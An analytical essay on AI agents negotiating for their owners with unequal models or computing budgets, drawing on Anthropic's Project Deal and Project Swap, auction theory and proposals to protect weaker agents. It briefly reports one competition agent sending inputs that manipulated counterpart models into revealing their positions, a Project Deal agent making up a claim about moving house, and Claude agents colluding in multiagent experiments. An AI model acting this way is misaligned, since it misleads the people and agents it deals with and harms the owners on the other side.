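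GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests. Warm agents gained more on average because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal in the rental and job negotiations. Dominant agents got more out of each deal but more often failed to reach one. As a hypothetical example, a warm agent that closes nine in ten sales and gains $18 on each averages $16.20 per negotiation, while a dominant agent that closes seven in ten and gains $22 on each averages $15.40.

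Warmth takes hardly any extra computation, but one of the most successful agents prepared extensively. It was instructed to reason step by step before negotiating and to keep this preparation hidden from its counterpart. It had to set its goals, judge the importance of each term, fix acceptable prices and a walk-away point, consider what the other side wanted, and compare several strategies. The agent earned the most points in the negotiations with several terms, ranked in the top 1–2% for creating joint value, and had the second-highest counterpart satisfaction in the competition.

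This is a single agent whose instructions differed from the others' in many ways, so we can't separate the value of reasoning from the value of a good checklist. But the result does suggest that telling the model what to think about helps, and a larger token budget doesn't provide that guidance.

Another agent did very well on price with much less thinking, by sending inputs that manipulated other models into revealing their positions. It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall ranking. In a one-off sale, its owner might not have cared whether counterparts were satisfied.

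### Unequal budgets for the same model

Liu and colleagues ran the clearest test of a one-sided advantage in computation. They let one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent simulate its opponent, while the other answered directly. Simulation with four candidates produced a gain of about 12 points, which greater capability can't explain because both agents used the same model. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the opponent in the simulations so that the simulating agent wouldn't have an unfairly good copy of its opponent.

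The advantage need not come entirely at the other side's expense. In the exchange game, the players' combined payoff was highest when both used simulation. But in the buyer–seller game the surplus is fixed, so if the agents reach a deal, every extra dollar the simulating agent gets comes from its counterpart.

When Gemini negotiated over price with Claude, Qwen and Llama, simulating its opponent improved its results by 4.1 to 6.9 points, while simply turning on its thinking mode changed them by between −2.2 and +1.7. Extra computation has therefore helped most clearly when it had a specific job, such as predicting a familiar opponent or keeping track of a deal with many terms. Agents that only used more reasoning tokens have reached deals faster but have not reliably got better deals for themselves.

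Even useful computation may cost more than it earns in a small sale. If the 12 points mean 12% of the surplus, they would be worth $4.80 in the sale with a $40 surplus and $24,000 in the students' property negotiation. The number of tokens depends on the length of the conversation, not the price, so an owner has far more reason to pay for simulation when selling a building. But the same two agents rarely negotiate more than one building sale, and without past negotiations the simulator has little data for modeling its opponent.

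## What happens to people represented by the weaker agent?

In most experiments so far, agents have bargained over imaginary goods for imaginary owners. In *Project Deal*, an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic let Claude agents trade its employees' real belongings for a week in December 2025. The company also secretly tested how people fared when a less capable model represented them.

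### One market, run four times

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic used the answers to write each agent's instructions and gave each agent $100 to spend. After the experiment, each owner received a gift card for $100 plus their agent's sales earnings, minus its spending.

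The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. The system gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could post an item, make an offer for somebody else's or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language and never asked their owners to approve anything, although the owners would have to hand over the goods. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) applies Thomas Hobbes's account of representation to such agents. Under that account, what a representative agrees to within its authority binds the person who authorised it.

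Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable models available. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus. Participants could watch one market of each kind on Slack, but they didn't know how the markets differed or which one was real.

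Random assignment matters because people who choose a better model may also have better things to sell. Here, many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions in both.

Opus represented everyone in the real market. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The goods included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Nobody lost money by having Haiku, because the deals in the mixed markets were only simulated.

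### What the weaker model cost

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per market | +2.07 | 0.001 |
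| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Selling price, for 44 items that each model sold once | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
| Selling price, estimated from all 782 deals | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Purchase price, estimated from all 782 deals | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The simplest evidence on prices comes from the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Some of the differences were large. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid up the price, while Haiku asked $40 and sold it for $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

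This comparison doesn't account for the buyer's model, so Anthropic also analysed all 782 deals from the four markets together, estimating a typical price for each item and how much each side's model changed it. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers, so the true effects could be trivial or nearly twice as large as the estimates. The average price was $20.05 (median $12), so each estimated effect was about an eighth of the average.

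The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's in the simulated sales of Zhu and colleagues, but the two effects were almost equal in *Project Deal*. If the *Project Deal* effects add up, they imply the following prices, compared with a deal between two Haiku agents.

| | Opus sells | Haiku sells |
|---|---|---|
| Opus buys | $0.23 higher | $2.45 lower |
| Haiku buys | $2.68 higher | – |

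The price hardly changes when both sides upgrade to a better model. A person represented by Haiku loses money on the price because other people have better models, and would lose almost nothing if everyone used Haiku.

The effects may not simply add together. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, so Opus may have done especially well against weak buyers. But these averages cover different items, and the Haiku buyers may just have bought more expensive ones.

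Anthropic also warns that the agents chose whom to deal with, so the price estimates may overstate how well Opus bargained if it was better at finding promising opportunities. Whether Opus gained from better bargaining or better opportunities hardly matters to an owner who only wants a good price.

The difference in the number of deals is harder to interpret. The average participant took part in between five and six deals per market, so two more is a big increase. But participants listed only about eight items each, so a 6.6-percentage-point increase in the chance of selling each one adds about half a sale per participant. Most of the extra deals were therefore probably purchases, which an owner may not want. In the real market, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

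The effect on the chance of a sale narrowly missed statistical significance. The data are about equally consistent with a useful advantage and a negligible one, so they don't show that the model made no difference to sales.

### Telling the agent to bargain hard

An owner with a weaker model might hope to make up for it with tougher instructions. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and another didn't want to look like a haggler in front of coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the owners who asked for aggressive bargaining.

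These owners' items sold for about $6 more, but the owners had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275). Aggressive instructions changed the chance of a sale by about 5 percentage points, which could easily be luck (p = 0.43). Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be luck (p = 0.778).

Anthropic doubts that the agents were simply bad at following instructions. One participant asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and the agent described wiping a tear from its eye while bargaining for a bike. However, playing a character takes different skills from negotiating a lower price.

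This evidence is weaker than the evidence on models because participants chose their own instructions. Someone who asks for hard bargaining may also overestimate what an old bike is worth. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect their agents' results. Instructions also mattered in the negotiation competition at MIT.

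### Did anyone notice?

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic asked participants to rate their deals. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with deals by Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.378).

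Participants also ranked the four markets by what their agents had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that people with weaker agents had no idea they were losing out, but the survey of 28 people is too small to prove that. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least as uneven as the observed 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of people in general would prefer their Opus results, a survey this size would detect this only about half the time.

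The fairness averages could also hide a difference. Opus got higher prices as a seller and lower prices as a buyer. If one end of the scale meant "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", these advantages would shift the ratings in opposite directions, and the shifts would cancel out in the average.

The participants may really not have noticed, though. Baronchelli argues that they could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. A seller who would have accepted $30 for a broken bike has no reason to feel cheated at $38. Anthropic could detect a difference of about $2.50 because it had hundreds of deals and sold many of the same items several times, but somebody selling a single bike can't make that comparison.

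But the participants could partly make this comparison, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets before they answered the survey. The bike's owner could have seen that it sold for $38 in one market and $65 in another, without knowing that the models were different. So the loss was less hidden than Baronchelli suggests, and many of the 28 still didn't prefer the market in which they had Opus.

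Perhaps they cared more about other things than the price. Someone clearing out a closet may care more about getting rid of the bike than about the last few dollars. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe people who use agents as trading off the quality of decisions against the effort they save. A buyer may be happy to pay $2.45 too much to avoid haggling with a colleague. Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for such a service, and 46% said yes. The rankings also depended on which items each agent had bought, and a person can easily overlook a few dollars' difference in price if only one of the markets got them the bike they wanted.

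People with weaker agents have little to complain about if the loss is small compared with the effort saved, but if they can't see the loss, they can't decide whether a better agent would be worth its price. The survey supports the view that the loss was unimportant, because participants could see the alternatives. In ordinary commerce nobody sees three other versions of the same sale, so Baronchelli's explanation, that people can't see the loss, is more convincing there.

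Anthropic could have learned more by telling participants which model had represented them in each market and then asking them to rank the markets again. Those who changed their rankings would probably be people who had cared about the loss but not noticed it the first time.

### Swapping books

The owner ended up with a duplicate snowboard because the agent didn't know what they already had, not because it bargained poorly. *Project Swap*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measured more directly how well agents understand what people want.

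Claude talked with each employee about their tastes for only five minutes before an agent went onto an open trading floor to swap that person's book for a summer read they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45 for a typical agent, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

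Suppose an agent trades one book for another that it thinks its owner will like better. If the pairs in the ranking are typical, the owner would still have preferred the original nearly four times in ten.

These gaps in what the agents knew limited the market more than how they traded. In *Project Deal*, at least one agent made up missing details. While arranging to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it claimed to have been busy moving into a new home.

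When Anthropic re-ran the book trading with other models and instructions, the model again made more difference to the outcomes than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in *Project Deal* because Anthropic varied the instructions itself, so they didn't depend on what kind of owner each agent had. The instructions may still have had some effect.

Knowing what the owner wants can matter more than getting a good price when the wrong item is worth much less to the owner. Suppose an agent has to choose between two items, and the right one is worth $20 more to its owner. An agent that chooses correctly 61% of the time costs the owner an average of $7.80 compared with one that is always right, about three times what a Haiku buyer lost on price in *Project Deal*. If the right item is worth only $5 more, the average loss is $1.95, slightly less than the loss on price.

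When people buy books and other goods based on personal taste, the owner of a weaker agent may therefore gain more from describing their tastes in detail than from paying for a better model, although a better model may also learn more from the same chat. With printer paper, there is little to describe, and the main thing an agent can still get wrong is the price.

### How small losses could add up

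Losing $2.45 on a single purchase is unlikely to bother anyone, but an agent may make hundreds of purchases. The next table shows the yearly losses of a hypothetical household whose agent negotiates 200 purchases and a hypothetical small trader whose agent negotiates 2,000 sales. Both are assumed to lose as much per deal as people with Haiku did in *Project Deal*. The low and high figures come from the confidence intervals.

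| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per purchase | $0.50 | $2.45 | $4.40 |
| Household's loss over 200 purchases | $100 | $490 | $880 |
| Loss per sale | $0.30 | $2.68 | $5.10 |
| Trader's loss over 2,000 sales | $600 | $5,360 | $10,200 |

The household could lose $490 a year without any one purchase looking like a bad deal. It could try to detect the loss by comparing two agents, but prices also vary for other reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of $10, the household would need about 260 purchases with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $2.45 per purchase. By then, the weaker agent would have cost it more than $600. The trader makes enough sales to run the same test within a few months.

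The biggest uncertainty is whether the loss per deal would be similar elsewhere. *Project Deal* involved second-hand goods with no fixed price, whereas shops sell most everyday products at fixed prices. A household might make only 20 negotiable purchases a year, which would reduce the central estimate to $49.

The loss may not grow in proportion to the price. If a weaker agent always overpaid by 12%, as in *Project Deal*, it would lose about $1,200 on a $10,000 car. But in Zhu and colleagues' simulated sales, which included cars and houses, the weak buyers paid only 1% or 2% more than the strong one, which would be $100 or $200 on the same car.

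The participants worked for an AI company, volunteered to let an agent trade for them, and dealt with colleagues while spending money their employer had given them, so they weren't typical consumers. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A company that profits from every extra dollar would have more reason to take advantage of a weak counterpart, so losses could be larger in real commerce.

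Both models also came from Anthropic, which benefits if customers believe the more expensive one pays for itself. The size of the gap may be specific to these two models, since bargaining styles vary a lot between developers' models.

If the estimates did carry over, the household would save money by paying for the stronger model as long as it added less than $2.45 to the cost of each purchase. But if the sellers upgraded too, prices would return almost to where they started, and everyone would pay more for computation. A household that couldn't afford to upgrade would keep losing $490 a year, which is a larger share of a small income than of a large one. Anthropic asks whether unequal agents will reinforce or even compound existing economic inequalities.

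People with no agent may face a different disadvantage. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or academic papers. The assistants tended to prefer those with descriptions written by a language model, more so than human judges did. If buyers' agents share this preference, someone who writes their own advertisement for a bike could have more trouble selling it than someone represented by Haiku.

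## What can protect the side with the smaller budget?

A household that loses a few dollars on every purchase can buy a better agent, but it must then keep up with the sellers' upgrades. Other protections limit what the stronger agent can do with its advantage, without making the agents equal. Pseudorandom moves, and coin flips that a simulator can't see, stop a stronger agent from predicting a weaker one. They help little in an ordinary sale, where the buyer wants a good price and doesn't need to be unpredictable.

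### Auctions where prediction is worthless

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents value an item at $40, $65 and $90. If they all bid their values, the third agent wins, pays $65 and gains $25.

The table shows what the agent with the $90 value would gain from three different bids.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $70 | Gain from bidding $90 | Gain from bidding $100 |
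|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| $80 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $95 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |

Bidding $90 is never worse than bidding any other amount. An agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays, so a lower bid can only make it miss a chance to buy the item for less than $90, and a higher bid can only make it win at a price above $90. This is true whatever its rivals bid and however long they thought about it. Economists call auction rules with this property strategy-proof.

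If the winner paid its own bid instead, predicting rivals' bids would be valuable. An agent that predicted its strongest rival would bid $65 could win with $66 and gain $24, while a weaker agent that bid its full value of $90 would win but gain nothing.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran a second-price auction with these three values 30 times with each of two Llama models. The agent with the $90 value won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly $90 in all 30 auctions. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from $75 to $100. Albayaydh and Zhao rightly conclude that a strategy-proof rule doesn't guarantee truthful bidding, but the winner's mistakes cost it nothing here, because any bid above the second-highest wins at the same price. With a bid of $75, the agent would have lost to a rival that bid $80, and with a bid of $100,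 it would have paid more than its $90 value against a rival that bid $95.

The agent still has to know how much its owner values the item, and the agents in Project Swap ranked only 61% of pairs of books as their owners did. A larger reasoning budget also helps when an item is worth the same to everybody but nobody is sure how much, like a used car that all the bidders plan to resell. A bidder with poor estimates then tends to win when it has guessed too high.

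Bidders can also agree not to compete. If the agent with the $65 value stays out, the price falls to $40, and that agent and the winner can split the $25 the seller loses. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in experiments on groups of Claude agents. A dishonest auctioneer can also cheat the winner by inventing a rival bid of $89 after seeing the real ones. Albayaydh and Zhao's auction format guards against late changes by making each bidder first send a hash, a digital fingerprint that fixes the bid without revealing it. The auctioneer could still enter a fake bidder at the start, but would have to guess how high it could bid without winning.

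### Why a sale between two parties is harder

In the sale between the $60 seller and the $100 buyer, there are no rival bids to set the price. The same principle could still make honesty safe if each side's report helped determine whether they trade but not the price that side pays or receives. The buyer would pay the seller's reported cost of $60, and the seller would receive the buyer's reported value of $100. Neither could gain by lying, but somebody else would have to cover the $40 difference.

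Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no cleverer rules can avoid this problem. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private, independent of each other and drawn from continuous ranges that overlap, so that a deal is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Then no rules for trading have an equilibrium that meets all three of these conditions:

- The two sides trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost, and never otherwise.
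- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts in money.

Protecting the side with the smaller budget requires giving something up, and one option is to give up some deals. The simplest way to do this is with a posted price. A marketplace fixes a price, say $50, and the two sides trade only if both accept it. Each agent only has to compare $50 with its own limit, so a stronger agent can't gain by out-reasoning the other.

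Suppose the value and the cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The table compares the posted price with two benchmarks. The second row uses the most efficient rules that work without a subsidy, which Myerson and Satterthwaite also identified for this case.

| Arrangement | Worthwhile deals made | Average gain per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal happens | 100% | $16.67 |
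| Best rules without a subsidy | 56% | $14.06 |
| Posted price of $50 | 50% | $12.50 |

The posted price loses half of the worthwhile deals but only a quarter of the possible gain, because the lost deals tend to be small. Most of that loss occurs because both sides keep their limits secret, a problem no rules can fully overcome. The remaining $1.56 per meeting is lost because the posted price is such a simple rule.

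That $1.56 is the cost of protection against a stronger agent. Under the best rules, both sides submit a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at $90 bids about $68, and a seller with a cost of $60 asks for $65. Each agent has to work out how far to set its price from its true value or cost, and a stronger agent may do this better.

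A neutral party who knows the market has to set the price. If the posted price is $50, the seller who needs at least $60 refuses, and the two sides lose their $40 surplus. A price of $80 would allow this sale, but the average gain over all meetings would fall to $8. If the seller's agent sets the price after working out the buyer's limit, it can simply post $100.

### Checking a claim without redoing the work

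A stronger agent can also gain from claims that its counterpart can't evaluate unaided. Some of these claims are much easier to check than to work out. Suppose a supplier says that two vans can deliver all 40 of a shop's orders by noon. Finding the routes may take a lot of computation, but once the supplier provides them, the shop's agent only has to add up the driving times. Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a certificate.

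The claim that two vans are not enough is harder to support, because the supplier can't list every possible set of routes. Interactive proofs can handle many claims of this kind by having a weak verifier question a strong prover and use randomness to catch it if it lies.

For example, suppose a seller offers two circuit designs and says the second is new. The buyer suspects that it is just the first design with the parts renumbered, but the designs are too large for the buyer's agent to tell. The agents can do the following:

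1. The buyer's agent secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two designs.
2. It renumbers the parts at random and sends the result to the seller's agent.
3. The seller's agent says which design the copy came from.
4. They repeat this 20 times.

An example with four parts shows why this works. Suppose the first design links the parts in a chain, and the second links one part to each of the other three. The seller's agent can tell which design a renumbered copy came from, because only the second has a part with three links. If both designs are chains, a copy could equally well have come from either, so the seller's agent has to guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. A larger reasoning budget doesn't improve those odds, because the copy contains no information about the coin flip.

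The buyer's agent only has to flip coins and renumber parts, however large the designs are. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that an efficient verifier can use interactive proofs to check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomical amount of time. That includes the claim that two vans are not enough. However, the prover may need more computation than even a strong agent can perform, so the theorem doesn't mean that every honest supplier can prove its case.

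These methods can check what follows from information that both sides already accept. A buyer's agent can check whether a delivery plan meets its deadlines, whether a total is right, or whether a package of terms scores as well on the buyer's own criteria as the seller says. It can't use them to check whether the seller's cost is $60, whether another customer has offered $90, or whether the seller intends to deliver, because no calculation can establish these facts from the negotiation alone.

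A digital signature helps verify some claims. A signed invoice for the parts supports the seller's claim about its cost, as long as the buyer trusts the company that signed it and the seller isn't hiding a discount. Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing anything else. A buyer with a signed bank statement could prove that it can pay $80 without revealing that it could also pay $100.

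### Random inspection

Some claims can be checked, but only at considerable expense. Suppose the seller says the item has a new battery, which raises the price by $15, and a reliable test costs $10. Testing every item would use up a quarter of the $40 surplus from each sale. Testing one item in ten costs an average of $1 a sale and can be enough to deter false claims if a seller caught lying has to pay a penalty.

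If the buyer tests with probability p and a lying seller forfeits a deposit D when caught, lying earns the seller an average of

15(1 − p) − pD

dollars. With p at 10%, honesty is the better policy once the deposit exceeds $135. With p at 20%, a deposit of just over $60 is enough. So the buyer can save on tests only if the seller has something substantial to lose. A $135 deposit on an $80 item may be unrealistic, and an agent that can reappear under a new name has little else at stake.

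The buyer also has to keep testing after the lying stops, although each test then looks like a waste of $10. Alice faced the same problem with Bobble's AI. If the buyer tests only when a test pays for itself, and keeps the $135 deposit of any seller it catches, about one seller in 15 has to lie before the buyer will spend $10 on a test. A marketplace can avoid this by committing to test 10% of sales. It should choose those sales at random after the sellers have made their claims, so that a stronger agent can't predict which ones will be tested.

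Sampling works similarly within a single deal. If a seller delivers 100,000 customer records and 5% are wrong, checking 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The buyer's agent would still need only 60 checks if there were ten million records. But if only one record in 1,000 is wrong, 60 checks will miss the problem 94% of the time, so sampling offers little protection against a single fatal error.

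### Telling the other side less

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that some deals fail when agents keep their limits secret, which might suggest that agents should reveal them. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten language models in *Who Should Know What?* and found that whether agents should reveal their limits depends on the model and the kind of market.

One of their settings was an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent named one price, and the rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one version, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while in the other they knew everyone's exact values and costs. The same model played all six agents, and the table shows how much of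 the possible surplus they realised over 30 markets.

| Model | Agents know the rankings | Agents know the exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The agents lost these gains by asking for too much. With Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the rules still paired buyers and sellers who could have realised over 99% of the surplus. But the sellers asked for more when they knew the buyers' values, and with nearly every model the buyers bid less when they knew the sellers' costs. If a seller with a cost of $60 asks for $95 because it knows the buyer can pay that, and a buyer with a value of $100 bids $65 because it knows the seller can accept that, they don't trade and lose the whole $40 surplus.

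Disclosure had a different effect in one-to-one bargaining. With four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal 70% of the time when they knew only whether a deal was possible, and 93% of the time when they knew each other's limits. That fits the theorem, but the deals became much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal by the Nash product, scaled so that an even split scores 1. The $95 price in the sale would score 0.44. GPT-5.1's average score across completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24 when the agents knew each other's limits.

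Most of the benefit went to the agent that made the offer. When GPT-5.1 agents had time for one offer and one reply, sellers who made the offer got 69% of the surplus without exact figures and 97% with them. Sellers who received the offer got 27% without exact figures and 0.4% with them. An agent that moved second could get the smaller share even if it alone knew the other's limit.

Allowing more messages reduced this advantage for several models. With exact figures and six messages instead of two, GPT-5.1 sellers got 75% when they started and 33% when the buyer did. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.92. A marketplace could therefore protect agents by guaranteeing them several chances to make a counteroffer. The extra messages didn't help with Grok 4.7, whose sellers still got 99% when they started and 17% when they didn't.

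Secrecy can also hurt a weak agent by hiding deals it would have liked. When two agents exchanged goods, learning the other side's exact values instead of just its order of preference reduced GPT-6 Sol's joint gains from 98% of the maximum to 91%, but raised those of the smaller GPT-6 Luna from 69% to 79%. The larger model seems to have found good exchanges without the exact figures and used the figures to press for a better share, while the smaller one needed them to find good exchanges. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better with exact figures.

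A mediator can use the information without passing it on. When Erdogan and colleagues gave a mediator the agents' exact values and had it look for the exchange with the largest total gain, the results were close to the maximum. A real mediator would have to ask the agents for their values, and they might lie to get a better share.

In most of these experiments the agents were copies of one model, so neither side was stronger. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four models with each other, and in the auctions all six pairings did worse with exact figures, by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged over both assignments of roles, so these results show how much disclosure hurts the pair but not how much the weaker model loses. It is still fairly clear that an agent should be free to say which terms matter most to its owner but should not reveal the $100 limit.

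### Limits that the agent can't break

An owner can also restrict what the agent may agree to. In the bargaining experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept deals worse than no deal in 9% of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side's limit. An instruction not to accept such deals works only if the model follows it, whereas a payment service that refuses any transfer above $100 works even if the agent has lost track of its limit or a manipulative message has persuaded it to pay $105. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that software design can help with several of the problems that agency law addresses when people act for others, and can arguably constrain an agent more firmly than the law constrains a person.

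A $100 cap protects only the buyer's security value, since a price of $95 would still go through. The cap can even help the seller if the buyer's agent agrees to anything the payment service will approve, because the seller can start at $110 and lower the price until a payment clears at $100. The agent therefore also needs its own, lower target. The owner also has to be able to express the limit as a number, which is easy for a phone but hard for a supply contract.

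### Fixed formats for negotiation

Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether stricter rules for the conversation lead to better results. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it values more, their combined value is 400. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but yields 300, or 75% of the maximum.

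Some pairs negotiated in free conversation. Others had to use a fixed format with separate message types for offers, acceptances and refusals. In a third version, a program also checked each message before passing it on. It rejected messages that broke the rules, such as offers made after the deadline, and flagged any offer that was worse for the sender than the sender's previous one. Each result comes from 30 negotiations between copies of the same model.

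| | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: negotiations that ended in a deal | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: share of maximum value in those deals | 75% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout: negotiations that ended in a deal | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout: share of maximum value in those deals | 76% | 84% | 83% |

The improvement in the number of deals is weak evidence. Albayaydh and Zhao's software recorded no deal in only three of Llama 3.1 8B's 30 free conversations, and they found from the transcripts that two of those three had ended in a deal, so the true deal rate was about 97%. A format with one unmistakable way to accept does at least prevent disputes over whether there was a deal.

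The format helped the more capable model find better exchanges, but the smaller one still did barely better than an even split. The planning tools in *PieArena* did more for weaker models, perhaps because they help an agent think, whereas a message format only controls what it sends. Checking cut the standard deviation of the smaller model's results from 15 percentage points to 8.

A format can also be too demanding for a weak agent. In a third task, three agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs within six rounds, using a strict message format. They succeeded once in 24 attempts.

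The study paired each model only with itself and measured the combined value, not how the agents divided it, so it doesn't show that a fixed format protects a weaker agent from a stronger one. The flag for worsening offers is the feature most likely to help, since it could catch an agent that keeps conceding by mistake. But the program in this test still sent flagged offers to the other side. Returning them to the sender for confirmation would protect the sender better.

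### Equal access and duties of fair dealing

Giving everyone an equally good agent would remove the source of the inequality. In Anthropic's Project Deal, prices hardly changed when both sides had the stronger model. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to compete to design and sell agents, which could make capable ones cheaper. But the newest models will probably still cost more than older ones, so competition may improve everyone's agent without closing the gap between them.

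Access to a good model may also not be enough. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) points out that a car dealer controls which prices it discloses and through which channels. If the dealer can shut out a shopper's agent, the shopper remains at a disadvantage however capable the agent is. The article is an interview with the head of CarEdge, which sells automated car-buying help and would benefit if dealers had to give agents access. The concern is still reasonable, because an agent has to see offers to compare them.

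Companies could instead limit how their agents treat others. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises an October 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while still seeking a reasonable outcome. The company had reportedly considered having users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was also weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

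Anthropic's Project Swap experiment suggests that rules against ruthlessness would barely worsen users' results but would also give little protection. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to also try to get everyone a book they liked. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result six times as much, so a polite agent with the better model would still do better than a ruthless one with the weaker model.

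Minimum standards could address capability more directly. The Project Swap researchers note that US stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. An exam could exclude agents that sell below cost or reveal their budgets when asked. It would give less protection to the owner of a competent agent that faces a better one, as when GPT-5-mini dealt with GPT-5.2.

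Enforcing any such duty also requires knowing who is responsible for the agent. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether this is the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that provides the model or the person who wrote the instructions. If a seller's agent lies about a battery, each of the three could blame another.

### Should a stronger agent hold back?

An agent works for its owner, so one that gives up money to help the other side is arguably failing at its job. The owner may also have paid for the stronger agent in order to get better deals. If it had to hand back whatever it gained, fewer people would pay for agents that can find a cheaper delivery option or a better exchange, and some of those discoveries benefit both sides. Capable models could also give negotiating skill to people who have never been able to afford a representative, as Michelle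 Vaccaro, first author of the study of the MIT competition, told the Financial Times.

She also warned that the gap in bargaining power could widen if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources, which is one argument for restraint. Another is that extra computation wastes money when it only moves the price from $80 to $95, because it creates nothing. Fear of exploitation can also prevent deals, as when an honest business stayed away from a partner who could read a password.

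These arguments support different rules for different kinds of advantage. A ban on false claims and on messages that manipulate other models would remove very little of value. The owner of a stronger agent would lose some income, but the agent could still look for better deals and bargain hard over price.

A duty to split the surplus fairly is much harder to justify, even for someone who thinks a price of $95 is unfair. The agents would have to report their limits, which no certificate or interactive proof can confirm, so the rule would reward whichever agent was better at lying about them. For example, a seller with a cost of $60 could report $80, and an even split with the buyer, whose limit is $100, would then set the price at $90.
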